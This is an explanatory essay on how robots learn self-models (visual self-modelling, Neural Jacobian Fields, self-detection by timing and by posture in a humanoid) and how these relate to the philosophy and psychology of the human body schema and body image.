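Hu and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 new images from each of two arms with differently oriented joints. Its predictions were closer to the real silhouettes than a random training image or the training image with the most similar joint angles. To locate the hand, they further trained a copy of the model on images that showed only the blue tip of the arm, then averaged the points that this copy marked as occupied. The physical arm used this estimate to trace a spiral in the air and to move around an obstacle. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the predicted and real images no longer matched. They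 retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images, and it learned to predict the bent shape.

Hu and colleagues had no direct measurement of the arm's three-dimensional shape, so they measured accuracy by comparing flat images. A model can do well on that test with its joints in the wrong place, as the comparison of two Panda models showed. Some movements barely change the images, such as the rotation of a nearly cylindrical Panda link about its own axis, so Chen and Tan had to supply a separate outline of that link. They also found that for three of the twelve joints on a simulated four-legged robot, the wrong axis matched the images better than the true one.

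### Clutter and noise

Hu and colleagues painted their robot arms black and blue, stood them in front of a plain background and separated robot from background by colour. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra reproduced the results on clean images using the original data and code. They also built a four-joint arm, for which the errors were slightly higher.

They then put the robot in front of other backgrounds and measured how well the colour method could still outline it. They divided the area shared by the predicted and true outlines by the total area the two covered, so a perfect outline scores 1. Against leaves, pigeons and an ordinary laboratory, the colour method scored between 0.15 and 0.25. In the laboratory it mistook dark objects for parts of the robot. A trained segmentation network that also used motion scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

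Image noise also increased the model's error. Blur, scattered black and white pixels, and random variation in brightness each raised it three- to fivefold. Before filtering, the model did worse than simply picking the most similar training image, which gives an error of 0.010 on the same scale. Filtering the images brought the model's error back to about 0.006, close to its level without noise. The researchers used a different filter for each kind of noise and knew which kind they had added, but a robot with dust on its lens would first have to identify the kind of noise.

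A better segmentation network can separate the robot from leaves and pigeons, but it would not be enough if a second robot of the same model came into view. The network would outline both robots correctly, and the program would need some other way to choose between them.

### Predicting how each visible point will move

Movement under the robot's own commands is one source of evidence. The MIT system that controls soft hands through a camera learns from it, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, explain in an early version of their 2025 paper. Their network starts from an image instead of joint readings. For any point in the space that the image shows, it predicts whether something solid is there and how the point will move if the motor commands change. The researchers call the second part a *Neural Jacobian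 Field*, because it gives every point its own Jacobian:

Δx = J(x, image) Δu

Here Δu is the change in the commands and Δx is the movement of the point x. On a soft finger, a point near the tip may have a much larger Jacobian than a point near the base. A point on the table should have a Jacobian of zero, since no command moves it.

The network trains on video that twelve cameras record over two to three hours while the robot carries out random commands. The program takes an image from one camera and predicts how every point will move under the next command. It then renders that movement as a second camera would record it and compares the result with that camera's actual video. The network can learn which motor moves which part without labels, because a change in one finger's command moves only the points on that finger.

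The trained system closed a 16-joint robotic hand into a fist, with errors under 3 degrees per joint and 4 mm per fingertip. Li and colleagues measured these errors with the hand's own joint sensors, which the controller had not used. They also attached 350 g of weights to a soft, wrist-like platform, which made it tilt visibly. The system still brought the platform to within 7.3 mm of its target without retraining, because it takes a new image at every step and can correct for an unexpected tilt.

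A Neural Jacobian Field suits a soft robot, which has no joint angles to give to an occupancy model. But it describes small movements from the posture in the current image, whereas the models of Chen and Hu can return the body's shape in a posture the robot is not in, with the camera off. Li and colleagues also point out that an image may leave out something that matters. For example, a camera may not show whether a robot's foot is touching the ground, which affects what a command to the leg will do. *BendGS* (2026) applies visual self-modelling to continuum robots, which bend along their length.

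### Telling bodies apart by timing

The twelve cameras filmed a single robot. When other things are moving too, a robot can use the timing of their movements to pick out its own body. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, took this idea from the psychologist John S. Watson. Watson had proposed that infants learn the usual delay between a motor command and the movement they see, and treat whatever moves after that delay as part of themselves.

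Stoytchev put six coloured markers on a robot arm and had it carry out 500 random commands over about 45 minutes. A program recorded the time from each command to the start of any visible movement. The delays clustered around 1.03 seconds, which is long because the arm's controller was slow. When a second robot moved independently in the same picture, the delays between the commands and its movements varied widely and did not shift this cluster.

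The program then used this delay to classify each marker. A movement counted as well timed if it began within 25 percent of the learned delay, or between about 0.78 and 1.29 seconds after a command. For each marker the program calculated two ratios:

necessity = well-timed movements / commands

sufficiency = well-timed movements / all movements of the marker

Necessity and sufficiency both had to exceed 0.75 for a marker to count as "self". Suppose a marker moves at the right time after nine of ten commands but also moves twenty times on its own. Its necessity is 0.9, but its sufficiency is 9/29, or about 0.31, so it counts as "other". Stoytchev had to calculate necessity separately for each combination of joints, because a marker on the shoulder does not move when only the wrist turns.

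With an independent second robot in view, the program classified all twelve markers correctly. Stoytchev then edited the video to create a second robot that copied the first with a lag of 0.66 seconds. If the program had already learned its delay, this was the easiest case, because the copy always moved too late. But if it had to learn the delay while the copy was present, it found two peaks and settled on a value between them, 1.36 seconds. A 25 percent margin around that value runs from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, which would just include the typical delays of both robots. Stoytchev regards this as a degenerate case, since two independent robots would not make the same movements for 45 minutes.

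In a final test, a television showed the arm live. Once the program allowed for parts of the arm being off the screen at times, it classified five of the six markers on the television as "self". The sixth was hard to track because its colour on the screen resembled the wall's. "Self" here covers anything that moves on cue, so the program treated the arm and its picture alike. The program also relied on easily tracked markers and did not build a model of the body's shape.

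### Telling bodies apart by posture

The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* identifies its own body by posture instead of timing. If its joint readings correspond to a raised left arm and only one body in the picture has its left arm raised, that body is its own. The robot must first learn what a raised arm looks like and which joint readings go with it. Yurun Chen, Tianyuan Gao and their colleagues wanted it to learn this without being told which body was its own.

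The researchers used a Unitree G1 robot, which has 29 joints and is about 1.3 m tall. A fixed camera just under 2 m in front of it recorded 25,667 images of the robot with a person. For a harder test, they generated 9,000 simulated images, each showing two identical robots, and trained a separate copy of the system on them. In both cases, a ready-made segmentation program outlined the two bodies in each image.

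One network turns the 29 joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a list of 16 numbers. A second network turns an outline into another list of 16. The program then calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists, which ranges from −1 to 1. After training, it selects the outline with the higher similarity as the robot's.

The networks learn by *contrastive training*, which compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. The joint readings at noon should match one of the outlines in the noon picture, though the program has no label for which one. They will probably match neither outline in a picture taken at five past, because the robot will have moved. In each round the program takes 32 moments and rewards the networks when each set of joint readings is more similar to the picture from its own moment than to the other 31 pictures. In mathematical terms, training minimises

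L = −(1/32) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the joint readings from moment i and the picture from moment j, and τ is a small number, 0.01, that magnifies differences in similarity.

Each picture has two outlines, so the program first combines their two lists into one, giving more weight to the outline that better fits the joint readings from that moment. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the first outline gets about 97 percent of the weight. Early in training, this choice is little better than a guess. A person's outline changes independently of the robot's joints, so only the robot's outline helps the program match joint readings to the right moment, and over many rounds the weight shifts to the robot.

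Accuracy beside a person fell from 99.69 to 85.82 percent when the researchers made the weighting ten times softer, a setting that would give the same two similarities weights of 58 and 42 percent. Accuracy also fell, to 89.74 percent, when they stopped scaling the outlines to a common size.

The researchers compared their system with a version that averaged the scores of the two outlines, and with four general vision-language models, which received the picture and the joint angles but no training on the task. Guessing would be right half the time.

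| System | Accuracy beside a person | Accuracy beside an identical simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training with weighting | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Contrastive training with averaging | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The vision-language results are near chance, except for LLaVA's 77 percent beside a person. That fell to 49 percent beside an identical robot, so LLaVA may have been picking whichever body looked like a robot. These models had no opportunity to learn how this robot's joint angles relate to its appearance, so the comparison does not test whether they could. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's newer GPT-6-Astra did worse at handling objects among mirrors, but that test did not involve recognising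 the robot's own body.

The contrastive system might also have relied on appearance when the other body was a person, but it was almost as accurate with identical robots, where appearance could not help. Joint readings were also much more similar to the robot's outline from the same moment than to its outline from other moments. A system that recognised only a robot's general appearance would not show that difference.

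The program removes each body's position and size in the picture before comparing it with the joint readings. If two identical robots held the same pose and faced the same way, their outlines would be the same and the program couldn't tell them apart. The researchers paired the simulated robots at random, so this would rarely have happened. A robot that copied another with a delay would be easier to reject by timing, provided the delay was already known.

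The task was also simpler than finding oneself in a crowd. The designers supplied a fixed external camera, the segmentation program and exactly two candidate bodies, one of which was always the robot. The system picks the better match and cannot answer "neither", so if the robot left the picture and two people remained, the system would pick one of them.

### From outlines to a humanoid body model

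The selected outlines then served as training data for an occupancy model, which takes the 29 joint angles along with the robot's position and orientation. As in Hu and colleagues' work, the program renders a predicted silhouette and compares it with the outline. But it uses a more standard rendering formula:

pixel = Σₖ Tₖ αₖ vₖ, with Tₖ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₖ₋₁)

Here αₖ is the fraction of light that point k blocks, Tₖ is the fraction that gets past all the nearer points, and vₖ is visibility, as before. If one point blocks 90 percent of the light, an equally solid point behind it can add at most 9 percent. Hu and colleagues had tried versions of this formula on their arm and got only black images. Common implementations treat the last stretch of each ray as infinitely long, which can make empty background look solid, so Yurun Chen's team ended it at the edge of the space around the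 robot.

The researchers tested how much depends on choosing the right body by swapping some of the robot's outlines for the other body's. They scored the resulting silhouettes by shared area, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The model scored 0.902 both with perfect outlines and with the ones the robot had selected. Swapping 10 percent of them lowered the score to 0.867, swapping 30 percent to 0.716, and swapping half to 0.107. As the errors increased, the model began to predict a faint second body where the other one stood.

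The researchers gave the model no link lengths or joint axes, but they told it which joints belonged to the torso and to each arm and leg, and they built the network so that left and right limbs shared part of their structure. This information is much less than a full description of the body, but the robot did not have to discover it.

They then tested the model on the physical robot. A person placed a small touch-activated light on a table, and the program adjusted the seven joints of the left arm to bring the predicted centre of the hand as close to the light as possible. The robot succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, with an average best distance of 51.3 mm. Attempts within 100 mm counted as successes because the hand is about 140 mm long and could switch on the light from that distance. Picking up a pencil would require more precision.

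In a harder version, the researchers put the light behind a board with a round hole 200 mm across. The arm had to reach through the hole without any part of the body hitting the board, so the planner checked each posture against the models of both the whole body and the hand. The arm reached the target in 10 of 14 set-ups.

The last test was *retargeting*, in which the robot copies a person's pose. A separate program estimated the positions of 11 points on the person's body from video. Because people and robots have different proportions, the system kept the direction of each limb segment but changed its length to fit the robot. It then searched for the 29 joint angles that brought the robot's predicted body parts closest to the adjusted points. Over 50 poses, the average error was 36.1 mm, or about 2.7 percent of the robot's height. Because the separate program supplied the person's pose,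 the robot's ability to copy it does not by itself show that the self-model can represent anyone else's body.

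## What distinguishes the body schema from the body image

The humanoid used what it had learned about its own shape both to reach for a light and to copy a person's pose. Many psychologists hold that people use the body schema for some such tasks and the body image for others. But researchers distinguish the two by different criteria, so a representation that counts as schema on one may count as image on another.

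In *Body schema and body image*, a review of the field, de Vignemont (2009) identifies three main criteria for distinguishing the body schema from the body image: whether a person can be conscious of the representation, how long it lasts, and what it is for. Head and Holmes relied on consciousness and duration, the neurophysiologist Jacques Paillard on purpose alone, Gallagher on purpose and consciousness, and the neuropsychologists John Schwoebel and Branch Coslett on purpose and duration. As a result, the same term can have opposite meanings. Paillard and the physician Jonathan Cole held that the body image represents the body as a whole, while Gallagher held that the body schema does. In *Relating different dimensions of bodily experiences*, Raoul and Grosbras (2023) add format to the list of criteria in use.

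### Consciousness and duration

Gallagher holds that nobody can become conscious of the body schema as such, and that people in motion attend to the world rather than to their limbs. De Vignemont replies that people can be aware of something without attending to it, and that they can sometimes bring the schema to mind. In one test, people decide whether a picture of a hand turned to an odd angle shows a left or a right hand. They usually do this by imagining their own hand turning until it matches, often without noticing. They perform just as well when they do it deliberately and consciously. Imagined movements obey many of the same physical limits as real ones, so imagining them probably draws on the representation that guides movement. People could then become conscious of the result of the calculations behind the schema, though not of the calculations themselves.

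The body image may not always be conscious. A patient who was unaware of things on the left could still make judgments about a burning house pictured there. In 2009, de Vignemont expected that people who ignore the left side of their body could likewise make perceptual judgments about it without awareness, but knew of no study that had tested this.

Duration looks more promising but does not cleanly separate the body schema from the body image, because a reach by a person or the two-link arm depends on both posture, which changes from moment to moment, and arm length, which does not. According to de Vignemont, the inverse model starts from a schema that includes limb sizes as well as current joint angles, whereas the forward model predicts only what the movement will change, such as the position of the hand.

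Even the long-term part of the body schema changes, though slowly. A child whose arms have grown may reach past the jam pot, and the error corrects the stored arm length. The body image also has short-term and long-term parts, from how an arm feels now to the lasting belief that one is tall. Duration is therefore useful for dividing each representation into parts, but it does not distinguish the body schema from the body image.

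### Describing the body and commanding it

That leaves function and format. De Vignemont and colleagues combine the two in their 2021 definition of the body schema, which they reach in three steps.

Their first version defines the schema as a representation of bodily properties that help in planning and controlling action, such as posture, size, the flexibility of the joints and the strength of the muscles. This definition is too broad. Someone lying half asleep may feel their legs stretched out on a cold sheet. Knowing the position of their legs would be useful if they wanted to get up, but they have no intention of moving, and it is unclear why the feeling should involve a representation for guiding action.

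Illusions cause a further problem. If an experimenter vibrates someone's biceps tendon, the person feels the still arm straightening, yet can reach for that hand more accurately than the feeling would suggest. The person seems to represent the elbow's angle twice. Both representations are useful for action, but one guides the reach more than the other.

The second version therefore adds that the information must be in a sensorimotor format, which the motor system can use without translation. Formats can also differ in precision. In an invented example, de Vignemont and colleagues suggest that the schema might represent an arm as 70.5 cm long, because reaching requires fine detail, while a visual and spatial representation might represent it only as between 69 and 71 cm. A sensorimotor format doesn't restrict the schema to any particular sense. Someone peeling a fig tracks the fingers and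 the knife by sight, touch and proprioception, and all of this information can contribute to the schema.

Format is a hard criterion to apply because researchers don't agree on what formats there are or how to tell them apart. If the only evidence that a representation has a sensorimotor format is that the motor system uses it directly, then the criterion of format adds little to the criterion of function.

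Even a precise map in the right format might only describe the body. To explain what else the schema does, de Vignemont and colleagues use the idea of *direction of fit*, which they trace to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If butter is on both lists but there is margarine in the basket, the shopper should change the basket and the detective should change the list. Perceptions and beliefs, like the detective's list, have a *mind-to-world* direction of fit because they are accurate only if they match how things are. Intentions, like the shopper's list, have a *world-to-mind* direction of fit. An intention to grasp a bottle succeeds if the person grasps the bottle, but it is neither true nor false.

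According to de Vignemont and colleagues, the body schema has both directions of fit. It is descriptive because it can be right or wrong about the position and length of the limbs. It is directive because it helps control movement. The inverse model has to work from the schema, so a person normally cannot help moving as if the schema were accurate. The schema also represents a movement's target posture, and if the body does not reach that posture, the motor system changes the command. The third and final version of the definition therefore adds that the schema's function is "both descriptive and coercive".

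The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls representations with both directions of fit *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. They lead to action without inference because the description already includes the command, which saves time and effort. By contrast, someone who reads that a pan is hot has to combine that information with a wish not to get burnt before it affects what they do.

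The directive part of this account suits posture better than arm length. A body can move until its posture matches the one the schema represents, but it can't lengthen an arm to match. When the schema has the wrong length, as in the case of the child reaching for the jam, the schema has to change. Arm length limits which commands will work but isn't itself a command, so "coercive" describes its role better than "directive", which de Vignemont and colleagues also use.

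### The parts of the body image

The body image has no comparable definition. De Vignemont remarks that it seems to consist of whatever is left over after researchers have described the schema. Schwoebel and Coslett (2005) kept the schema and split the remainder into the body structural description, which is a map of how body parts fit together, and *body semantics*, which is knowledge of what body parts are called, what they are for and how they group into kinds. They supported the division with evidence from patients who had different disorders.

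| Representation | Format | What it covers | Disorder linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body schema | Sensorimotor | Posture, limb size and other information for movement | Apraxia: difficulty with skilled movements that weakness or loss of sensation does not explain |
| Body structural description | Visuo-spatial | The boundaries of body parts and their positions relative to each other | Autotopagnosia: inability to locate parts of one's own body |
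| Body semantics | Conceptual and linguistic | The names, uses and categories of body parts | Body-specific aphasia: loss of words for body parts |

One patient with autotopagnosia tried to assemble a picture of a body from tiles. Her result was at the level of a four- to six-year-old, but she was happy with it. Patients like her can generally still use the body parts they cannot locate, unless they also have apraxia.

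Of the three representations, only body semantics is plainly conceptual. A person needs the concept of a joint to know that wrists and ankles are both joints, but may need only a spatial map to register that the wrist lies between the hand and the forearm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bodily awareness suggests that such a map could be what Peacocke calls a *scenario*, a nonconceptual representation that locates things along axes fixed to parts of the body, without units of measurement. Therefore, a representation that isn't a body schema, because it is too coarse or doesn't directly influence movement, can still be nonconceptual.

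### Patients who can point but not feel

Much of the evidence for separate representations comes from *double dissociations*. If one patient can do task A but not task B, and another can do B but not A, neuropsychologists infer that the tasks depend on at least partly separate systems. Paillard found this pattern in two kinds of patient who had lost bodily sensation.

*Deafferentation* is a loss of sensory signals from the body. A few people have lost touch and proprioception below the neck after a rare disease of the sensory nerves. They can still move, and they still feel heat, cold and pain, but with their eyes shut they do not know where their limbs are. They have to learn to guide their movements by sight. Paillard studied one such patient, GL, and Gallagher and Cole wrote about another, IW, in 1995. Gallagher and Cole concluded that these patients lack major parts of the body schema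 and compensate by consciously using the body image.

The contrasting patient had *numbsense*, a condition that Paillard and two colleagues described in 1983. People with numbsense have lost feeling on one side of the body through brain damage, sometimes so completely that they can cut or burn themselves without noticing. They can't say where someone has touched them on that side, or show the place on a picture of the body, but to their own surprise they can point to the spot with the other hand. Another patient with numbsense, JA, could not say where one arm was after an experimenter had moved it, but could point to it accurately. Paillard inferred that numbsense damages the body image and spares the schema, and that deafferentation does the reverse.

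De Vignemont doubts that deafferented patients lack a body schema. With practice, their movements become automatic enough that they can talk while moving, much as an experienced driver can talk while driving. Blind people guide their movements by proprioception instead of sight, and they are still thought to have a body schema. Deafferented patients do the opposite, so their schema may give more weight to vision. Travieso and colleagues found that when GL could see, she pointed to her own hand as well as she pointed to a picture. On their interpretation, her difficulty was with using touch without sight, not with action itself.

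The numbsense results are open to a different objection. Patients had to answer yes or no to report a touch, and a patient with only a faint signal might cautiously answer no. Pointing does not involve that decision, so a faint signal might be enough to guide it. Harris and colleagues used forced choices to test both detection and location in healthy people, who could not locate touches they had failed to detect. The researchers suspected that numbsense patients would do no better if tested in the same way. Numbsense patients also became as bad at pointing to the place as they were at naming it when they had to do both at the same time.

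In 2009 Anema and colleagues described two patients, JO and KE, whose contrasting errors avoid the yes-or-no problem. Both could feel touches on the hand, though less well than healthy people. They had to point to the touched place, sometimes on the hand itself and sometimes on a drawing of a hand. JO was accurate only on her own hand, and KE only on the drawing. JO could also point to ordinary visual targets and return her arm to an earlier position, so a general problem with sight or proprioception does not explain her errors. De Vignemont considers this pair perhaps the most convincing case for separating the schema from the visual and spatial part of the body image. The pair provides no evidence about body semantics, and little information is available about the two patients' brain damage.

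Even good dissociations do not settle how many body representations there are. De Vignemont lists more than thirty disorders of bodily awareness, including finger agnosia, in which people cannot tell their fingers apart, and Cotard syndrome, in which they may believe they are dead. A body image that has to account for both explains very little, but giving each disorder its own representation would make the list of representations almost endless.

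Researchers also disagree about how to interpret personal neglect, in which people fail to explore one side of their body, for example when combing their hair. Coslett attributed it to a damaged body schema and Gallagher to a damaged body image, while de Vignemont thinks it is probably primarily a problem of attention.

### Bodily illusions in healthy people

Experiments on healthy people avoid the difficulties of interpreting brain damage. In *Dissociating body representations in healthy individuals*, Kammers, van der Ham and Dijkerman (2006) blindfolded participants and vibrated the biceps tendon of the right arm, so that the elbow seemed to straighten. In another condition, participants held their right knee with the vibrated arm, and the knee seemed to sink. Participants then used the left arm either to reach for the body part or to match its position. The researchers expected reaching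 to rely on the schema and matching on the image. The illusion affected matching significantly more than reaching, and the difference was greatest when the arm was not holding the knee.

Matching also involved moving an arm, so the contrast was not simply between moving and judging. In a second experiment, the researchers added a passive matching task. The results were similar to those for active matching, and both differed from those for reaching. De Vignemont and colleagues describe the motor response in this research as immune to the illusion, but Kammers and colleagues conclude only that the illusion affected reaching and matching differently.

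The *rubber hand illusion* allows a similar comparison. A participant watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand with a brush while a second brush strokes the participant's own hidden hand. If the strokes are in time, many participants feel the touch on the rubber hand and judge their own hand to be closer to the rubber one than it actually is. Strokes out of time produce little or no illusion.

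Kammers, de Vignemont and two colleagues tested movement as well as judgment in an experiment that Bownds (2008) reported in *Knowing where and knowing how to get there*, a title taken from a phrase of Paillard's. After the stroking, participants could see neither the rubber hand nor their own hands. They reported where they felt the stroked hand was, reached for it with the other hand, reached with it for the other hand, and grasped a stick with both. Their reports shifted towards the rubber hand, but their fast movements did not, whether the stroked hand was the target or was doing the reaching. When they reported the position again after moving accurately, they still placed the hand too close to the rubber one.

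Botvinick and Cohen, who introduced the rubber hand illusion in 1998, found that pointing shifted towards the rubber hand. But their participants could point slowly and adjust the movement as they went. De Vignemont suggests that slow pointing can be a way of reporting a position, and so reveals the body image even though it is a movement.

Later experiments found that the rubber hand illusion sometimes affected faster, more practical actions too. Kammers, Kootker and colleagues (2009), in *How many motoric body representations can we grasp?*, hid the right hand of eleven women beneath a rubber hand. The thumb and index finger of each hand were either 4 or 6 cm apart. After a minute of synchronous stroking on both digits, the participants closed their eyes and grasped a cylinder they had seen earlier. They opened their hand an average of 7.1 mm wider on the way to the cylinder if the rubber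 hand's digits had been 6 cm apart rather than 4. The starting position of their own hand made an average difference of 4.6 mm.

The rubber hand's effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.0 mm. All the stroking in these trials was synchronous, so the figures alone do not separate the illusion from the effect of looking at a wide-open hand for a minute. De Vignemont, who discussed the experiment before it was published, reports that the rubber hand influenced the grip only after synchronous stroking.

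In *Viewing and feeling touch modulates hand position for reaching*, Zopf, Truong and colleagues (2011) also found an effect on fast reaching. They placed a rubber hand 20 cm to the right of the participant's hidden right hand. After the stroking, a line appeared on a touch screen, and the participant had to reach for it immediately without seeing the hand, covering half the distance within 600 milliseconds. If the motor system's estimate of the hand's position is too far to the right, a reach planned from that estimate will land too far to the left.

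The 14 participants' reaches landed on average 19.0 mm left of the line after synchronous stroking and 10.5 mm left of it after asynchronous stroking. The difference of 8.5 mm is about 4 percent of the distance between the two hands. The movements already differed in direction about 90 milliseconds after they began, so the shift was probably part of the movement plan. Zopf and colleagues suggest that the earlier reaching experiment may have missed the effect because its tasks involved both hands, while their own used only the stroked hand.

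Physiological evidence also supports a link. *Visuo-proprioceptive recalibration and the sensorimotor map* cites earlier experiments by the same researchers in which vision and proprioception gave conflicting information about a finger's position. As people adjusted their sense of where the finger was, the excitability of their motor cortex changed, but only in the area for that finger.

These findings suggest that illusions can affect the body schema, but less than they affect the body image. Apelian, Terhune and de Vignemont (2023) write in *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* that in several cases illusions affect perceptual responses considerably more than motor ones.

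### Tools and self-protection

The schema can also change when a person's senses are intact. In an experiment by Cardinali and colleagues (2009), which de Vignemont and colleagues describe, participants repeatedly used a long mechanical grabber. When they later grasped objects with their bare hand, they moved as if their arm had become longer. They did the same when pointing to the tops of objects, although they had never pointed with the grabber. A longer arm in the schema would explain both changes, while a habit specific to grasping would not explain the change in pointing.

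But people do not usually come to feel that a grabber is part of them, and they feel no pain when it falls. De Vignemont and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of body schema. The *working* schema guides exploration and the use of objects, represents the hands in most detail and readily includes tools. The *protective* schema guides movements such as pulling a foot out of scalding bathwater. It covers the whole body but normally leaves tools out, because people could not stir a fire with a poker if they protected it as they protect their fingers. The protective schema may also give the working schema a default to return to when someone puts a tool down.

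According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people in the rubber hand illusion who feel more strongly that the hand is theirs also react more strongly when an experimenter threatens it. The illusion can therefore affect responses to danger even when it has little or no effect on reaching, so an experiment that tests only reaching may miss part of what the body schema does.

### How the schema and the image could influence each other

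*How do the body schema and the body image interact?* (Pitron, Alsmith and de Vignemont, 2018) defends the view that the body schema and the body image help to construct each other. One alternative is that a single representation of the body's size and layout serves both action and perception. This would explain why most people's movements fit the body they perceive, but it makes dissociations between action and perception puzzling. Another alternative is that the two representations develop independently, in which case their usual agreement needs explaining.

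The proposal uses a Bayesian model of the brain, in which the brain estimates something by combining new sensory signals with *priors*, the expectations it already has. More reliable sources get more weight. If two independent sources give values a and b for the same quantity, with variances σₐ² and σ_b², the combined estimate is

estimate = w a + (1 − w) b, with w = σ_b² / (σₐ² + σ_b²)

Suppose the body schema represents someone's arm as 70 cm long, while a distorting mirror makes it look 76 cm long. If the body image gives the two values equal weight, it will represent the arm as 73 cm long. The schema could then use the image as one of its own priors, and if it gives the image a weight of one tenth, its estimate will rise to 70.3 cm. The two representations have influenced each other but still differ. The unequal weights reflect the usual assumption, mentioned by de Vignemont and colleagues,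 that the schema influences the image more than the reverse. A successful reach then confirms the way the brain constructed the schema, while a failed reach gives the brain a reason to revise it.

The same arithmetic makes the rubber hand results harder to interpret. The brain could combine the seen position of the rubber hand with the felt position of the real one in every task, but give vision more weight in a judgment than in a reach, so that the same signals produced different answers. De Vignemont argues that different weights and different penalties for error would produce two types of body representation. A sceptic could reply that the brain has one store of information about the body and calculates a new answer from it for each task. De Vignemont acknowledges that a difference between judging and reaching does not rule this out, since one representation might serve two functions.

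Evidence from disorders is also inconclusive. Apelian and colleagues mention people with Alice in Wonderland syndrome who feel very tall, as if on stilts, but walk normally, which suggests that their body image is distorted and their body schema is intact. But Pitron, Alsmith and de Vignemont list the same syndrome and anorexia as disorders in which the schema and image are sometimes consistent with each other.

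To find out whether a distorted body image has also distorted the body schema, researchers need a test that measures only one of them. In a popular test of the schema, people judge the narrowest gap between two sliding doors that they could walk through. They may do this by imagining the walk, but Raoul and Grosbras object that they may also be thinking about how wide their body looks. Having them walk through the gap does not remove the problem, because they may still attend to their size. Tests of the body image have similar difficulties. People can estimate their size by choosing among altered photographs of themselves or by marking lengths on a scale, but the results of the two methods do not correlate.

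### One schema for the whole body or several for its parts

A person can touch their foot with one hand and their face with the other. The brain might manage this with only *local* schemata, each representing one body part, or it might also need a *global* schema that represents how the parts connect.

To show why the connections matter, de Vignemont and colleagues imagine Scatty, a creature whose body consists of two detached hands. Scatty could grab an elephant's trunk and tail at the same time, but a human could not, because human hands are joined by arms to a single torso. A global schema would constrain the local ones to fit such limits, so that the movement planned for one hand depended on where the rest of the body could go.

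Alsmith has questioned whether the brain needs a global schema for this. The body's parts constrain one another physically whether or not the brain represents the connections, and every movement produces sensory feedback that reflects those constraints. Local schemata that adapt to the feedback would come to fit together without a global schema to coordinate them. No sense is dedicated to the body as a whole, so a global schema would have to get its information from the local ones, which would then already contain the structure it was supposed to provide. De Vignemont and colleagues leave the question open.

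Merleau-Ponty and, more recently, Gallagher deny that the body schema is a representation at all. On their view it is a set of sensorimotor functions without content, so it has neither a format nor a direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry connects this view with a phrase from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, on which the body can be "its own best model". Phantom limbs make it difficult to extend this idea to all awareness of the body, because some people still feel an arm decades after losing it, and a missing arm cannot serve as its own model.

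## Where robot self-models fall between schema and image

A robot's learned self-model is software that engineers can open, test and change, so it should be easier to classify as body schema or body image than anything in a patient's brain. Some models can be classified fairly clearly by their function, format, direction of fit and updating. For others, the classification depends less on what the model contains than on which other programs use it.

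### Models of geometry and models of shape

Chen and Tan's kinematic model stores the axis of each joint, while an occupancy model returns whether the body fills a given point. Robots have used both to reach for things, so both seem to serve the schema's function of guiding action. But Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used their occupancy model to find an unplugged motor, and someone could use it just to draw the arm on a screen. The same model could therefore guide action in one robot and only depict the body in another.

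The two models differ more in format. A kinematic model takes in joint angles and returns positions in metres. On an arm whose motors accept target angles, "elbow at 45 degrees" can be either a reading or a command, so the angles need no translation into motor terms. But a controller must convert a desired hand position into joint angles before the arm can move there.

An occupancy model also takes in joint angles, but its outputs describe points in space, so its format is largely visuo-spatial, like that of the body structural description. It contains less information than a body structural description. A basic occupancy model marks no boundary between forearm and upper arm, so it does not represent the elbow as lying between them. Format may also vary within a single network. In Chen and colleagues' model, the part that processed joint angles had learned something about movement, although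 the network as a whole predicted only shape.

Both models have a mind-to-world direction of fit. If the kinematic model lists the forearm as 0.25 m long but the forearm measures 0.20 m, the model has to change. According to de Vignemont and colleagues, the human schema also represents the posture a movement is meant to reach. Neither robot model contains such a target, because a separate controller or planner holds the goal. The models are "coercive" only in a weaker sense. A controller with no other source of information has to move as if its model were accurate, which is why the arm with the shortened forearm stops 5 cm from the block. If someone disconnects the controller, the model still describes the body but no longer coerces anything.

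Updating is the least helpful criterion for telling schema from image, since both have short-term and long-term parts in humans, and so do the robot models. Joint readings supply the robot's current posture from moment to moment, while the stored geometry or shape stays fixed until a program refits it.

### A body schema inside a control policy

Some robots have no separate planner and rely on a *policy*, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Many policies contain no identifiable body model. In *Body Schema Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a body representation into the policy itself and named it after the human body schema.

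Their policy computes movements in batches of 16 time steps. It starts each batch with random commands and removes the randomness over several rounds, using what it learned from demonstrations about good commands. In each round, it builds a *latent body schema* from the current draft of the movement and the robot's joint readings. The schema has one set of numbers for each joint, one for each link and one for the whole body. It is "latent" because training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers stand for. Information passes from each link to the next through learned screw motions. These have the same mathematical form as the joint movements in Chen and Tan's model but need not match any physical axis.

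The policy then uses each joint's numbers as a query to pick out the parts of the camera image that matter for that joint, and it uses the result to correct the joint's commands. In the next round, it builds a new schema from the corrected draft. A change in the planned movement can therefore change which part of the image the policy uses, which can in turn change the plan.

This design fits de Vignemont and colleagues' definition better than the other two models do. The latent schema is used only to generate movement. Its contents lead directly to commands for particular joints, so its format is about as close to sensorimotor as a robot's can be. It also resembles Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, because it combines the robot's current posture with the movement the robot may be about to make.

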